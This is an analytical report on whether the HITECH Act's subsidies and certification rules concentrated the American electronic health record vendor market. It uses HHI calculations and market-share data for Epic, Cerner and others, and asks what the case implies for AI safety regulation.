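# Did health IT mandates concentrate vendor markets, and what does that predict for AI safety regulation?

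## What did the government require of health record software, and how is market concentration measured?

An electronic health record (EHR) is software that clinics and hospitals use to keep patients' records, orders and notes. A full system also shows laboratory results and scans, sends prescriptions electronically, and warns a doctor when a new drug would interact with one the patient already takes. Only about 5% of American doctors had a full system in 2009, according to *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress from April of that year. The systems were expensive to install and maintain, doctors saw little financial return from them, and they mostly could not exchange data with each other.

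President Obama had signed the HITECH Act two months earlier as part of the economic stimulus. The government paid doctors and hospitals to adopt certified EHRs under the act, and later cut Medicare payments to those who did not. Doctors and hospitals adopted the software quickly. In *The HITECH Era in Retrospect*, Halamka and Tripathi (2017) called the computerization of more than 5,000 hospitals and 500,000 physicians "something miraculous", but devoted most of their essay to what had gone wrong. The hospital market for this software is now highly concentrated, and it is not obvious how much of that concentration the federal program caused.

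Hospitals and office practices are the two main groups of buyers, and they need different software. A hospital needs software that runs wards, a pharmacy, operating rooms and an emergency department. A three-doctor practice needs appointments, notes, prescriptions and billing, and could not afford the hospital's system. In their 2010 merger guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained that they often define a market by type of customer, particularly where sellers negotiate prices individually. They gave the example of glass jars. Most buyers could switch to plastic or metal if glass became expensive, but baby food makers could not, so jars for baby food might count as a market of their own. A hospital facing a price rise is in much the same position, since it cannot switch to software built for a small practice. A single share of "the EHR market"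 is therefore not very informative, because a vendor can dominate hospitals while selling very little to office practices.

### What the government paid for

Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, paid each participating physician 75% of the charges it allowed that year, up to a cap. For physicians who started in 2011 or 2012, the cap was $18,000 in the first year, then $12,000, $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000, for a total of $44,000. Physicians with many patients on Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, could instead have the government cover 85% of up to $25,000 in allowable costs in the first year and up to $10,000 in each of five more years, for a maximum of $63,750.

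According to the Congressional Research Service, a hospital's full payment was $2 million plus $200 for every discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th in a year, with the total scaled by Medicare's share of the hospital's patients, including an adjustment for charity care. The hospital received the full amount in its first year and 75%, 50% and 25% of it in the next three. A hospital with 10,000 discharges and a Medicare share of one half would start with about $3.8 million before scaling and collect roughly $1.9 million in the first year and $4.7 million over four years. The flat $2 million made the formula more generous per patient to small hospitals.

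*The “Meaningful Use” Regulation for Electronic Health Records* (Blumenthal and Tavenner, 2010) put the total at up to $27 billion over ten years. Blumenthal ran ONC, the federal health IT office, and Tavenner was second in command at the agency that runs Medicare. The Congressional Budget Office had earlier estimated $32.7 billion in extra Medicare and Medicaid spending through 2019. It expected 45% of hospitals and 65% of physicians to have adopted health IT by 2019 without a new law, and about 70% and 90% with it. By that forecast, a large market was coming either way, so HITECH did not necessarily cause the changes in that market after 2009.

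### Certification and meaningful use

To earn the money, a provider had to use a certified product in ways the government specified.

ONC wrote the certification criteria, accredited private laboratories ran the tests, and private certification bodies authorized by ONC issued the certificates. ONC set up a temporary version of this program in June 2010 and a permanent one in January 2011. By the time Congress passed HITECH, the Certification Commission for Healthcare Information Technology, a nonprofit created by industry associations, had already certified more than 150 products for hospitals and practices. HITECH made a large sum of money conditional on certification.

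"Meaningful use" was the name for what providers had to do with the software, and it had three stages. For Stage 1, which covered 2011 and 2012, officials first proposed that hospitals meet all of 23 objectives and clinicians all of 25. They received about 2,000 comments, many objecting that few providers would pass an all-or-nothing test. The final rule required 15 core objectives for clinicians and 14 for hospitals, plus any five from a menu of ten. Most objectives had a numeric threshold. A clinician had to keep a problem list for more than 80% of patients, send more than 40% of permissible prescriptions electronically, and enter at least one medication order by computer for more than 30% of patients on medication. The core objective on exchanging data with other providers was much easier to meet, since it required only one test of the system's capacity to do so.

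Stage 2 added requirements, including that hospitals let patients view, download and transmit information about their admissions online. Each stage required new software functions, so each came with a new certification edition, a dated set of criteria that a product had to pass. ONC's *2015 Edition Health Information Technology (Health IT) Certification Criteria* (2015) covers this history up to that year, and ONC's list of its own rules extends it to 2024.

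| Criteria | Final rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 Edition | July 2010 | Stage 1 of meaningful use |
| 2014 Edition | September 2012 | Stage 2, and a revised Stage 1 |
| 2015 Edition | October 2015 | Stage 3 |
| Revised 2015 Edition | May 2020 | Data access under the 2016 Cures Act |
| Further update | January 2024 | Algorithm transparency, newer data standards |

Vendors struggled to keep up. In 2014, enough products certified to the 2014 Edition were late that the government let affected providers keep using 2011 Edition software that year.

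Penalties began in 2015. Under the law as enacted, a physician who was not a meaningful user lost 1% of Medicare payments that year, 2% in 2016 and 3% from 2017, and the penalty could rise to 5% if fewer than three-quarters of eligible physicians had complied. Hospitals lost a quarter of their annual payment increase in 2015, half in 2016 and three-quarters from 2017. If the normal increase was 3%, a hospital without a certified EHR lost 0.75 percentage points in 2015 and 2.25 in 2017. Small rural "critical access" hospitals had a gentler schedule, and officials could grant hardship exemptions for up to five years.

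### Who had to comply

All these duties fell on providers, and formally vendors had none. The Stage 1 final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Medicare and Medicaid programs; electronic health record incentive program. Final rule* (2010), sets conditions for professionals and hospitals, who had to show that they used certified technology. Congress authorized "voluntary certification", and nothing in the Act gave a federal agency new power to make a private company adopt a standard. As a fallback, Congress directed the head of ONC to offer providers an EHR for a nominal fee unless the market was already meeting their needs.

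In 2015, ONC estimated that developers would spend between $260 million and $403 million over four years preparing products for the 2015 Edition. It declined to call this a compliance cost because it considered the spending "investments which health IT developers voluntarily take on" and could expect to recover with a return.

That is correct as a description of the law but hard to take seriously as a description of the business. The mandate reached vendors through their customers. A hospital that chose an uncertified system gave up millions of dollars and later paid a penalty as well, so a vendor without a certificate had very little to offer it. Halamka and Tripathi wrote that vendors "had to meet complex certification requirements", and they thought the larger burden was indirect, because programmers who were building features for certification were not building what users had asked for.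 Both have had long careers in health IT, but their essay is an opinion piece and they measured nothing. Still, the incentive they describe follows from the payment rules, whether or not one accepts their verdict on the program.

### The concentration index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Take each firm's market share as a percentage, square it, and add up the squares:

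HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. The index rises as firms become fewer or more unequal in size, as the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* explains.

Suppose five vendors, A to E, supply 35%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 10% of a country's hospitals. The squares of these shares are 1,225, 625, 400, 100 and 100, which add up to an HHI of 2,450.

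Whether that counts as high depends on the year. From 1982, the US merger guidelines defined a market above 1,800 as "highly concentrated". In 2010 the Department of Justice and the FTC raised that threshold to 2,500 and defined 1,500 to 2,500 as "moderately concentrated". In 2023 they returned the threshold to 1,800, which, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, better reflected the law and the risks to competition. The same invented market would therefore be moderately concentrated in a 2018 study and highly concentrated in a 2024 one. Published work on EHR vendors uses both sets of cut-offs, so comparing the numbers is safer than comparing the labels.

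The agencies wrote these thresholds for judging mergers, and they also look at how much a merger would raise the HHI, which is twice the product of the two firms' shares. If D and E merged, the HHI would rise by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200, to 2,650. Under the 2010 guidelines, that would have invited scrutiny but no presumption against the deal, which required an increase of more than 200. The 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold for presuming a merger illegal (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and an increase of more than 100 in a market above 1,800 is now enough. In February 2025, after the change of administration, the FTC confirmed that the 2023 guidelines were in effect, and the Department of Justice said it would use them "until further notice". A high HHI is not unlawful in itself under either version, because a firm may have become large by selling better software.

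Market share also depends on what is counted. The agencies normally use revenue. In their 2010 guidelines, they added that where customers sign long contracts or face switching costs (the money, time and disruption of changing vendor), revenue from recently won customers may better indicate a firm's competitive strength. The EHR market fits that description well. Researchers may instead count hospitals, beds or clinicians. A vendor that sells mainly to large hospitals will have a larger share of beds than of hospitals.

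### Vendor count, entry, concentration and entrenchment

Arguments about what HITECH did to the market often slide between four different outcomes, and evidence for one gets used as evidence for another.

The number of vendors is the easiest measure to obtain and probably the least informative. If ten small firms with 1% each replaced vendor E in the example, there would be 14 vendors instead of five, but the HHI would fall only from 2,450 to 2,360. If one company then bought all ten, there would be nine fewer vendors and the HHI would return to 2,450. If the ten closed instead, and their customers moved to A, B, C and D in proportion to those vendors' sizes, the HHI would rise to about 2,900. The HHI therefore depends much more on where the customers go than on how many firms disappear. Counts of certified vendors can also mislead because ONC certifies modules as well as whole EHRs, so a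 company on the official list may sell only one component.

Entry means new firms starting to sell. Many firms can enter without increasing the number of vendors, if as many leave. The largest vendors can also extend their lead while many firms enter, because a new company can get its product certified and never sign a hospital as a customer.

The HHI measures market concentration, or how much of the market the largest firms hold at a given time. It cannot show whether they are the same firms as five years earlier.

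The HHI does not measure entrenchment, a lasting advantage that makes incumbents hard to displace whatever the merit of their product. Suppose firms A and E trade places over five years, so that A falls from 35% to 10% of the market and E rises from 10% to 35%. The HHI is 2,450 at both dates, although the leader has lost more than two-thirds of its share. In their 2010 guidelines, the agencies accepted that even a highly concentrated market can be very competitive when shares shift like this. They worried more about a firm that raises its prices relative to its rivals and keeps its share. Evidence of entrenchment therefore has to come from stable shares, from prices, and from what happens when customers try to leave. Entrenchment can arise without a government program, through switching costs or through network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more users choose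 it.

The government set technical requirements for health record software, meeting them cost money, and a few vendors ended up with most of the hospital market. People raise this case in debates over AI rules because it looks like a precedent for safety rules favoring the largest AI developers. But HITECH also paid customers to buy the regulated product and then penalized them for going without it, which AI safety laws do not do.

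## Did health record vendors become fewer and larger after 2009?

The biggest vendors became larger, but the number of vendors more than doubled in the three years after the HITECH Act and fell only later. Epic Systems, a privately owned firm in Wisconsin, was third in the hospital market by number of hospitals in 2016 and has since moved well ahead of its competitors. It now supplies 44% of American acute care hospitals, and those hospitals have 57% of the beds.

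Some published studies describe a highly competitive market, and others describe something close to a monopoly. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in which customers the researchers counted, in which years, and whether they counted hospitals, beds or clinicians.

### More vendors at first

The most encouraging numbers come from electronic prescribing. *HITECH Spurs EHR Vendor Competition and Innovation, Resulting in Increased Adoption* (Joseph and colleagues, 2014) uses data from Surescripts, the network that carries electronic prescriptions from clinicians' software to pharmacies. It counts the vendors with at least one active prescriber, meaning someone who had sent an electronic prescription within a 30-day period, in the first quarter of each year from 2008 to 2012. There were 96 such vendors in early 2009, when the HITECH Act became law, and 229 in early 2012. Of those three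 years, the last saw 58 vendors enter. The number of active prescribers rose from about 103,000 to 402,000 over the same period.

They also calculated the HHI from each vendor's share of prescribers. It was 814 in 2008, 1,022 in 2009 and 876 in 2012. All three figures are far below the threshold for a highly concentrated market, although the 2009 figure was just above 1,000, the threshold for moderate concentration under the guidelines then in force. They concluded that HITECH had made the industry more competitive.

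The study's own numbers are more mixed than that. The HHI fell after 2009 but was still higher in 2012 than in 2008, so the trend depends on the starting year. The ten largest vendors held 72.4% of the market in 2008, 76.0% in 2009 and 77.5% in 2012. The HHI could fall while their combined share rose because the shares within the top ten had become more even. The number of vendors soared, but most of the newcomers were tiny. In 2012 the average top-ten vendor had 31,120 prescribers, while the study's totals imply an average of about 410 for the other 219 vendors. That ratio of 75 to 1 was up from 27 to 1 in 2009.

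This may also not have been one market throughout. In early 2008, 59% of the prescribers used stand-alone prescribing tools instead of an EHR connected to the network, so the earliest figures partly cover a different product. The data also miss some EHR companies, because many bought their prescribing function from another vendor. By September 2012, 396 vendors had a federally certified product that at least one clinician had used to qualify for payment.

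*Evolving Vendor Market for HITECH-Certified Ambulatory EHR Products* (Gold, Hossain and colleagues, 2013) uses data on clinicians who attested to Medicare between January 2011 and October 2012 that they met the Stage 1 requirements for incentive payments. To avoid counting anyone twice, it includes only the 100,877 clinicians, 93% of the total, who used one complete EHR from one vendor. These clinicians used products from 353 vendors, 16 of which had 75% of the market. Another 271 vendors had fewer than 100 clinicians each, and 127 of those had ten or fewer, so more than three-quarters of the vendors together had at most about 15% of the clinicians.

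Almost 800 vendors had a certified product for offices and clinics in late 2012, more than twice as many as these clinicians used. Some of the others served Medicaid practices or sold only components, but many probably had few or no customers.

Gold and colleagues found a low HHI for the country as a whole and for most kinds of practice. The main exception was practices with more than 50 professionals, where the market was more concentrated. The index had barely moved since the end of 2011, so they saw no sign of consolidation. In the spring of 2012, they also interviewed ten vendors, which together had 57% of the market. The vendors agreed that Stage 1 had set a low bar for entry and thought a shakeout was possible as the requirements became harder.

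The pattern was similar for hospitals, where vendors became more numerous and competition increased overall between 2006 and 2010. Vest, Yoon and Bossak (2013), in *Changes to the electronic health records market*, followed 3,447 hospitals over this period. They calculated the number of vendors and the HHI separately for each hospital referral region, an area whose patients tend to use the same major hospitals. Small hospitals accounted for most of the change, and neither measure moved much for large hospitals.

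Some of that increase in competition may come from how the HHI is calculated. Suppose a region has four hospitals, and only one has an EHR. If the calculation leaves out hospitals that still use paper, the HHI is 10,000, because one vendor has the whole market. When a second hospital buys from a different vendor, the HHI drops to 5,000, although the first vendor hasn't lost a customer. A market therefore tends to look more competitive as more hospitals adopt EHRs, and hospitals were switching from paper throughout the period.

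ONC staff co-wrote both clinician studies, and ONC paid for the one by Gold and colleagues. Three Surescripts employees also co-wrote the prescribing study. There is no particular reason to distrust the counts, which come from transaction and payment records, but the word "spurs" in the prescribing study's title implies causation, which a before-and-after comparison can't establish. A bigger limitation is that these studies end early. The study by Vest and colleagues ends before Stage 1 began, and both clinician studies end in 2012, before Stage 2 introduced harder certification criteria, so they describe the market when it was easiest to enter.

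### Hospitals after 2012

New contracts already showed the hospital market narrowing. KLAS Research's *Clinical Market Share 2013* (2013) reported that two established vendors, GE Healthcare and QuadraMed, had effectively dropped out, and that Cerner and Epic had won a large majority of new hospital contracts since meaningful use began. It also reported that the two took more than three-quarters of new hospitals in 2012, with Epic winning about two for every one that Cerner won. At roughly those shares, 50% for Epic and 25% for Cerner, the two would contribute 2,500 and 625 points to the HHI, so an index of new business would have exceeded 3,100 that year.

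The index for software hospitals already had was less than half as high. Hospitals rarely replace these systems, so national market shares take years to change even when a few vendors win most new contracts. KLAS counted nearly 1,500 hospitals with more than 200 beds. Of these, 405 had chosen a new system since HITECH, and another 443 still had an outdated system or none and would have to choose one in the coming years.

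The main national data series comes from Holmgren and Apathy's *Trends in US hospital electronic health record vendor market concentration, 2012–2021* (2023). Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues (2026) use it in *A problem of Epic proportion* to argue that Epic is a monopoly that needs regulation. They report that the HHI rose from 1,452 in 2012 to above 2,500 by 2018, that Epic's share of acute care beds rose from 20.6% to 46.5%, and that Epic and Cerner's combined share rose above 70%.

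Abulibdeh and colleagues place all of this between 2012 and 2018, but the 46.5% probably belongs to 2021, the last year of the original study. Epic was in only 22% of hospitals in July 2017, according to federal data, and in 31% in 2020, according to KLAS. Hospitals that use Epic are larger than average, and in 2024 its share of beds was 1.3 times its share of hospitals. At that ratio, Epic would have had about 40% of beds in 2020, so 46.5% is plausible for 2021 and hard to believe for 2018. The direction of the trend is clear despite the doubt about the year.

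Hospitals in the Medicare program report whose certified products they use, and the federal data come from those reports. Healthcare IT Today's *Cerner Tops List Of Hospital Vendors For Medicare EHR Incentive Program* (2016) and Health Data Management's *Top 20 hospital application vendors* gave the figures for July 2016. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic surpasses Cerner as most-used certified health IT vendor* gave figures a year later, and the latest are in ONC's *Certified Health IT Developers Reported by Hospitals* (2025).

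| | July 2016 | July 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals reporting | 4,474 | 4,520 | 4,046 |
| Developers reported | 175 | 186 | 89 |
| Hospitals using Epic | 869 | 997 | 1,836 |
| Hospitals using Cerner | 1,029 | 994 | 997 |
| Hospitals using Meditech | 953 | 935 | 699 |

In July 2017, eight years after HITECH, the top three vendors were within 62 hospitals of one another, and a different vendor had just taken the lead. By 2023 Epic had almost as many hospitals as Cerner and Meditech combined had in 2017. Cerner's total barely changed over those years, so the net losses were among the vendors below it. Meditech had 236 fewer hospitals. McKesson had 444 hospitals in 2017 and Allscripts had 243. Altera Digital Health, which now owns products that both used to sell, had 282 in 2023.

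The fall from 186 developers to 89 probably exaggerates how many disappeared. ONC's *EHR Developers Reported by Health Care Providers Participating in Federal Programs* (2017) describes the totals for 2011 to 2016 as cumulative, so a company that lost its last hospital in 2013 could still be in the 2016 figures, while the 2023 figures cover a single year. The 89 are also not all separate competitors. They include Surescripts, Florida's health department and the in-house technology arm of the hospital chain HCA. Medhost and Imprivata each appear twice under different company names.

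For more recent years, the best source is KLAS, which counts signed contracts and checks them with the hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic gains more ground in hospital EHR market share* reports that, by KLAS's count, Epic gained 176 hospitals in 2024, its largest net gain on record, and was the only vendor to gain any. Its share of hospitals rose from 39.1% to 42.3%. Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022 and renamed Oracle Health, lost a net 74 hospitals. KLAS also found that, for a decade, large health systems choosing a new EHR had picked only Epic.

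KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* counted 164 hospitals affected by a purchase decision in 2025, down from 272 in 2024. Epic still gained 77 hospitals and ended the year with 43.7% of hospitals and 56.9% of beds, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Oracle Health had 21.9% of hospitals, Meditech 14.7%, TruBridge 7.6%, Altera 2.9% and all other vendors together 9.2%.

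These figures are estimates. Oracle Health has refused for two years to give KLAS a list of its new customers, so KLAS may have missed some of them, especially small hospitals. But it would have to have missed a great many to change the conclusion that the market became more concentrated. In 2017 the top three vendors held 66% of the acute care hospital market, according to *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption*, and by the end of 2025 the top three had 80% of hospitals.

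In these last years, the market became more concentrated mostly because hospitals switched to Epic. Mergers had little direct effect on the index. Altera's parent company, N. Harris, bought Medhost in January 2025, which left one fewer independent vendor, but combining Altera's 3.0% share with Medhost's 2.3% adds only about 14 points to the index. Epic's gain of 3.2 percentage points in 2024 raised its contribution by about 260 points.

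### Counting hospitals or beds

KLAS reports market share by hospitals and by beds, so readers can see how much the choice of measure matters. HIT Consultant published the full list for the end of 2024. The totals in the table add the squared shares before rounding them.

| Vendor | Share of hospitals | Squared | Share of beds | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 42.3% | 1,789 | 54.9% | 3,014 |
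| Oracle Health | 22.9% | 524 | 22.1% | 488 |
| Meditech | 14.8% | 219 | 12.7% | 161 |
| TruBridge | 7.6% | 58 | 2.4% | 6 |
| Altera | 3.0% | 9 | 3.0% | 9 |
| Medhost | 2.3% | 5 | 1.2% | 1 |
| Azalea Health | 0.4% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| HHI, these vendors | | 2,605 | | 3,680 |

The remaining vendors would add at most 45 points by hospitals and 14 by beds. The HHI for the same month is therefore about 2,600 by hospitals and about 3,700 by beds, and Epic's larger share of beds accounts for more than the whole difference. Epic's 42.3% of hospitals alone contributes about 1,789 points, just short of the current threshold for a highly concentrated market, while its 54.9% of beds contributes about 3,014, which exceeds the older threshold of 2,500.

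Epic's share of beds is higher than its share of hospitals because it sells to big hospitals. Before Oracle took over Cerner, Epic had 58% of hospitals with 500 or more beds and Cerner had 27%, according to KLAS data reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic, Cerner growing EHR market share with increased hospital consolidation*. TruBridge sells to small hospitals, so its share of hospitals is three times its share of beds.

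Both units are valid. Bed counts probably track revenue, the agencies' usual measure, more closely, since a 700-bed hospital pays far more for its software than a 25-bed one. They also better reflect how many patients' records are in one company's product. But the hospital count is more useful to a small hospital looking for a vendor.

Whether market share is measured by hospitals or by beds also affects when the market appears to have become concentrated. Treating the July 2017 federal counts as market shares gives an HHI of roughly 1,650. That is hard to reconcile with the figure above 2,500 by 2018, unless that figure weights hospitals by their beds, as the shares that Abulibdeh and colleagues quote beside it do. Measured by number of hospitals, the HHI probably stayed below 2,500 through 2023. KLAS's figures for the end of that year give 2,332 points for the top three vendors, and the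 smaller ones would bring the total to between 2,400 and 2,450. The HHI passed 2,500 in 2024 and reached about 2,670 in 2025.

So a critic who says the hospital market was highly concentrated by 2018 and a defender who says it was only moderately concentrated could both be right, at least under the thresholds of the time. They would also agree on the direction of change.

National figures can also understate local concentration. If ten regions of equal size each had a different monopolist, the national HHI would be 1,000, but every hospital would face a local HHI of 10,000. Vest and colleagues measured concentration in local markets for this reason, so their index is not comparable with the national ones.

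### Clinicians

The difference between hospitals and offices shows most clearly when both are studied in the same place over the same years. *Consolidation in the Electronic Health Record Market, 2009-2017* (Mandeville, Rahman and Gardner, 2020) used the HHI to measure vendor concentration in Rhode Island, both for doctors who worked in hospitals and for those who saw outpatients. Vendors consolidated in both markets, but the inpatient market became highly concentrated in 2015, while the outpatient market was still competitive in 2017. Rhode Island is small enough that one hospital group's decision can move the inpatient index a long way, so the exact year means little for other states. Still, the difference within this study shows that optimistic and pessimistic findings don't differ only because researchers used different data or years.

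In federal data from the same period, the leading vendors also differed between hospitals and office-based clinicians. In July 2016, Epic was third among hospitals but first among clinicians, with 83,674 users to Allscripts' 33,123, according to Healthcare IT Today. Cerner was first among hospitals and sixth among clinicians.

Clinicians' software has concentrated a good deal since then. In 2013 Epic supplied 22% of the clinicians who had achieved meaningful use, according to federal data reported in Pennic (2013), *Its Not Even Close, Epic Systems Make Up 22% of Ambulatory EHR*. By June 2016 its share was 30%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic tops EHR vendors used by physicians attesting to MU*. However, the same article counted 75,903 clinicians on Epic's 2014 Edition software, which is only 22% of the 337,432 in the program. More than 630 vendors supplied at least one clinician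 in the program, and five vendors supplied 60% of them.

In 2023, 61.9% of clinicians reported using an Epic product, according to ONC's *Certified Health IT Developers Reported by Clinicians Reporting for Promoting Interoperability* (2025). Cerner had 12.4% and athenahealth 7.9%. The number of developers had fallen from more than 630 to 193, partly because the earlier total was cumulative and covered a larger group of clinicians. Epic's rise is much too large to be explained by these differences in counting.

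These federal percentages are not market shares. ONC counts a provider once for every developer whose certified product it reports, and many report several. A hospital that uses Epic for its main record, a second company's software for its laboratory and a third's for secure messaging would count toward all three companies' totals. In 2023 the 4,046 hospitals appear 8,353 times, about two developers each, so the percentages add up to roughly 206%. Clinicians average about 1.4 developers each. Treating the hospital percentages as market shares would give an HHI of about 3,580, more than 1,000 points above the HHI implied by KLAS's shares for the same year.

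The overlap also raises the figures for individual vendors, though by less. In 2023 Epic was in 45.4% of hospitals by the federal count and 39.1% by KLAS's, Cerner in 24.6% and 23.4%, and Meditech in 17.3% and 16.0%. Some of the gap may also be because the two sources cover slightly different sets of hospitals.

There is no comparable KLAS series for clinicians. If Epic was the main system for nearly all of the 61.9% of clinicians who reported it, Epic alone would contribute about 3,800 points to the HHI, more than four times the total that Joseph and colleagues found for 2012. Such a high HHI would not necessarily mean that small independent practices had few choices, because the federal total combines them with large groups and hospital-owned clinics. As early as 2012, Gold and colleagues found that almost all of Epic's users were in the largest practices or worked in several settings.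 More than three-quarters of the other developers on the 2023 list had fewer than 500 clinicians each, and many specialize in a single field such as eye care or dermatology.

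## Did the federal programs cause the concentration?

The federal programs probably caused only part of the concentration. HITECH favored large vendors by pushing hospitals to buy quickly and by making vendors pay for each new certification edition. But Epic was strong among big health systems before the subsidies began, and it made its largest gains after the government had paid out most of the money. The popular explanation, that compliance costs drove out small firms and left the market to large ones, fits the number of vendors fairly well but explains much less of the leaders' market share.

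### The cost of a new edition

A vendor spends roughly the same amount on a new certification edition whether it has fifty users or fifty thousand, because its programmers write the new functions once. Call this fixed compliance cost F. Let m be the margin the vendor earns from one user over the life of the edition, after paying for support and sales. A vendor with N users then makes mN − F, and it breaks even when

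N = F/m

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $600,000 and each user brings in a margin of $1,000 a year for three years, so m is $3,000. The vendor needs 200 users to break even.

| Users (illustrative) | Edition cost per user | Total margin minus edition cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $60,000 | −$570,000 |
| 100 | $6,000 | −$300,000 |
| 200 | $3,000 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $600 | $2.4 million |
| 30,000 | $20 | $89.4 million |

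The ten largest vendors averaged about 31,000 prescribers each in early 2012, roughly the size shown in the table's bottom row. Gold and colleagues found that 271 of the 353 vendors in their study had fewer than 100 clinicians who had qualified for Medicare payments. Under the table's invented numbers, all 271 would lose money on the edition.

The $600,000 is at least the right order of magnitude. ONC expected developers to spend $260 million to $403 million on the 2015 Edition. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to which ONC belongs, later projected that 458 developers would have 2015 Edition products that record patient data. Dividing the expected spending by 458 gives very roughly $570,000 to $880,000 per developer.

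HHS estimated in a 2019 proposed rule, *21st Century Cures Act*, that supporting one new type of data, clinical notes, would take 1,900 to 4,800 hours per product, or about $190,000 to $481,000. Testing would cost much less, about $475 per criterion. These are officials' estimates, not figures from vendors' accounts, and HHS assumed that every developer would face the same range of costs. The spending is also uneven over time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), summarizing the department's estimates, noted that the 2015 Edition could cost developers more than $100 million in a single year. A small firm has to fund its share before it earns any of that money back.

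The calculation may make small vendors look worse off than they were. Gold and colleagues counted only clinicians who had qualified through Medicare with one complete product, so some of the 271 had other paying customers. A company that sells a single component also has fewer criteria to meet, which lowers F.

HITECH raised m as well as F. A physician could collect up to $44,000 from Medicare, so the customers of a vendor with just 100 physicians could collect up to $4.4 million in total. With those payments available and the first set of criteria easy to meet, even a tiny vendor could have a sensible business. That business was much worse a few years later, when the criteria were harder and a physician's last annual payment was $2,000. The same program could therefore draw vendors in and later push them out.

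### Developers across three editions

HHS found that the number of developers fell by 22.1% between the 2011 and 2014 Editions and the number of products by 23.2%. If more than three-quarters of vendors had really been below the break-even point, the 2014 Edition should have eliminated most of them.

| | 2011 Edition | 2014 Edition | 2015 Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | about 1,020 (implied) | 793 | no count |
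| All products | about 1,410 (implied) | about 1,080 (implied) | 830 (projected) |
| Developers of products that record patient data | no count | 588 | 458 (projected) |
| Products that record patient data | no count | 710 | 545 (projected) |

The implied figures are back-calculated from the department's percentages. The 2015 Edition figures are projections that HHS made by assuming the 2014 totals would fall at the same rate again. Citing them as evidence that consolidation continued is circular, because they assume it did. When HHS made the projection, only 41 of the 793 developers also had a product certified to the 2015 Edition.

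HealthTechZone (2014) reported a larger drop in certified systems, of almost 60%, from about 3,800 to about 1,600, and said that physicians were leaving small vendors for larger ones. The article appeared in October 2014, during that year's certification delays, so some of the missing systems were probably just late. Its totals are also much higher than those implied by HHS's percentages, so it must have counted something different.

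By contrast, the blog post *Consolidation and other insights from the 2014 Meaningful Use EHR Market Share* (2014) cited a count by the review site Software Advice, in which the number of vendors whose customers had achieved meaningful use grew by 25% in a year. If that count was cumulative, as ONC's own totals were, it could not have fallen, even if many vendors had closed. The 22% decline is the most believable of these figures.

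The decline was also from a peak that HITECH had helped create. *“Meaningful use” of electronic health records and its relevance to laboratories* reports that the official list had 115 systems from 79 vendors soon after federal certification began. The list was new and many vendors had yet to apply, but 793 developers is ten times as many.

More importantly, the smallest vendors had too few customers for their exits to change the market much. In Gold and colleagues' data, the 271 smallest had at most about 15% of the clinicians. Suppose all of them had closed and their customers had spread across the other 82 vendors in proportion to size. Each remaining vendor's share would have grown by a factor of 1/0.85, and the HHI by the square of that, about 1.38. Joseph and colleagues calculated an HHI of 876 for prescribers in 2012, so the index would have reached only about 1,200. If those customers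 had all chosen a single leading vendor that already had 20% of the market, it would have reached about 1,700, still below the current threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Small vendors mattered even less in hospitals. Six companies supplied 92% of the hospitals that had reported using 2014 Edition software by July 2016, according to Health Data Management. The timing also doesn't fit the explanation that compliance costs caused the concentration, because Epic and Cerner were already winning more than three-quarters of new hospital business in 2012, before hospitals needed the more demanding 2014 Edition.

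The compliance argument is stronger for middle-sized hospital vendors. They could afford to certify, but programmers diverted to compliance, the problem Halamka and Tripathi complained about, could not work on catching up with Epic. This may well be true, but it would be hard to test without the vendors' internal records.

### How much buying did the subsidies cause?

HITECH might also have concentrated the market by sending many orders to established vendors. That depends on how many of the orders it caused, which is hard to estimate because the program was national and there is no group of ordinary hospitals outside it to compare with.

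*Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using the payment formula. Some hospitals stood to receive much more than others relative to their operating costs, mostly because they had more Medicare and Medicaid patients. If the money mattered, adoption should have sped up more at these hospitals after 2008 than at hospitals with less to gain. The study covers only independent hospitals, because a chain's head office may choose for all its members. It counts a hospital as an adopter once it had signed a contract for electronic ordering or electronic physician notes.

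By this measure, adoption rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. Without the subsidies, it would have reached an estimated 67% in 2011 and 77% by 2013, so HITECH sped up adoption by about two years. Adopting hospitals received $6.2 million on average, but only 10 of every 77 had adopted because of the money, so each extra adoption cost $6.2 million × 77/10, or about $48 million.

The estimate is imprecise. The subsidies raised the average hospital's chance of adopting in a given year by about 70%, from a base of 9.6%, but the data are compatible with an increase as small as 22%. The study leaves out small rural critical access hospitals and stops in 2011, years before the penalties, so the 2013 date is an extrapolation. Survey data make HITECH's effect look larger. Batt and Appelbaum (2025), in *Financialization through Health IT, Part I*, cite a rise in hospitals' annual adoption rate from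 3.2% before the program to 14.2% after the payments began. But this before-and-after comparison includes any growth that would have happened without HITECH.

If Dranove and colleagues are even roughly right, HITECH led hospitals to make many purchases slightly earlier, within a few years, rather than creating the hospital market. This could still have affected concentration, because being able to install many systems at once is a bigger advantage for a vendor when hospitals are rushing to buy. It could also have made incumbents richer. Dranove and colleagues noted that seven vendors already had 75% of the market and might have captured some of the subsidy by raising prices, although the paper did not test this.

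### Deadlines and an easy first test

Hospitals had reason to hurry, because penalties were coming and Medicare paid less to those that started in 2014 or later. According to *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption*, larger vendors met the certification criteria sooner in the short time available, which steered buyers toward companies that already had a large market share.

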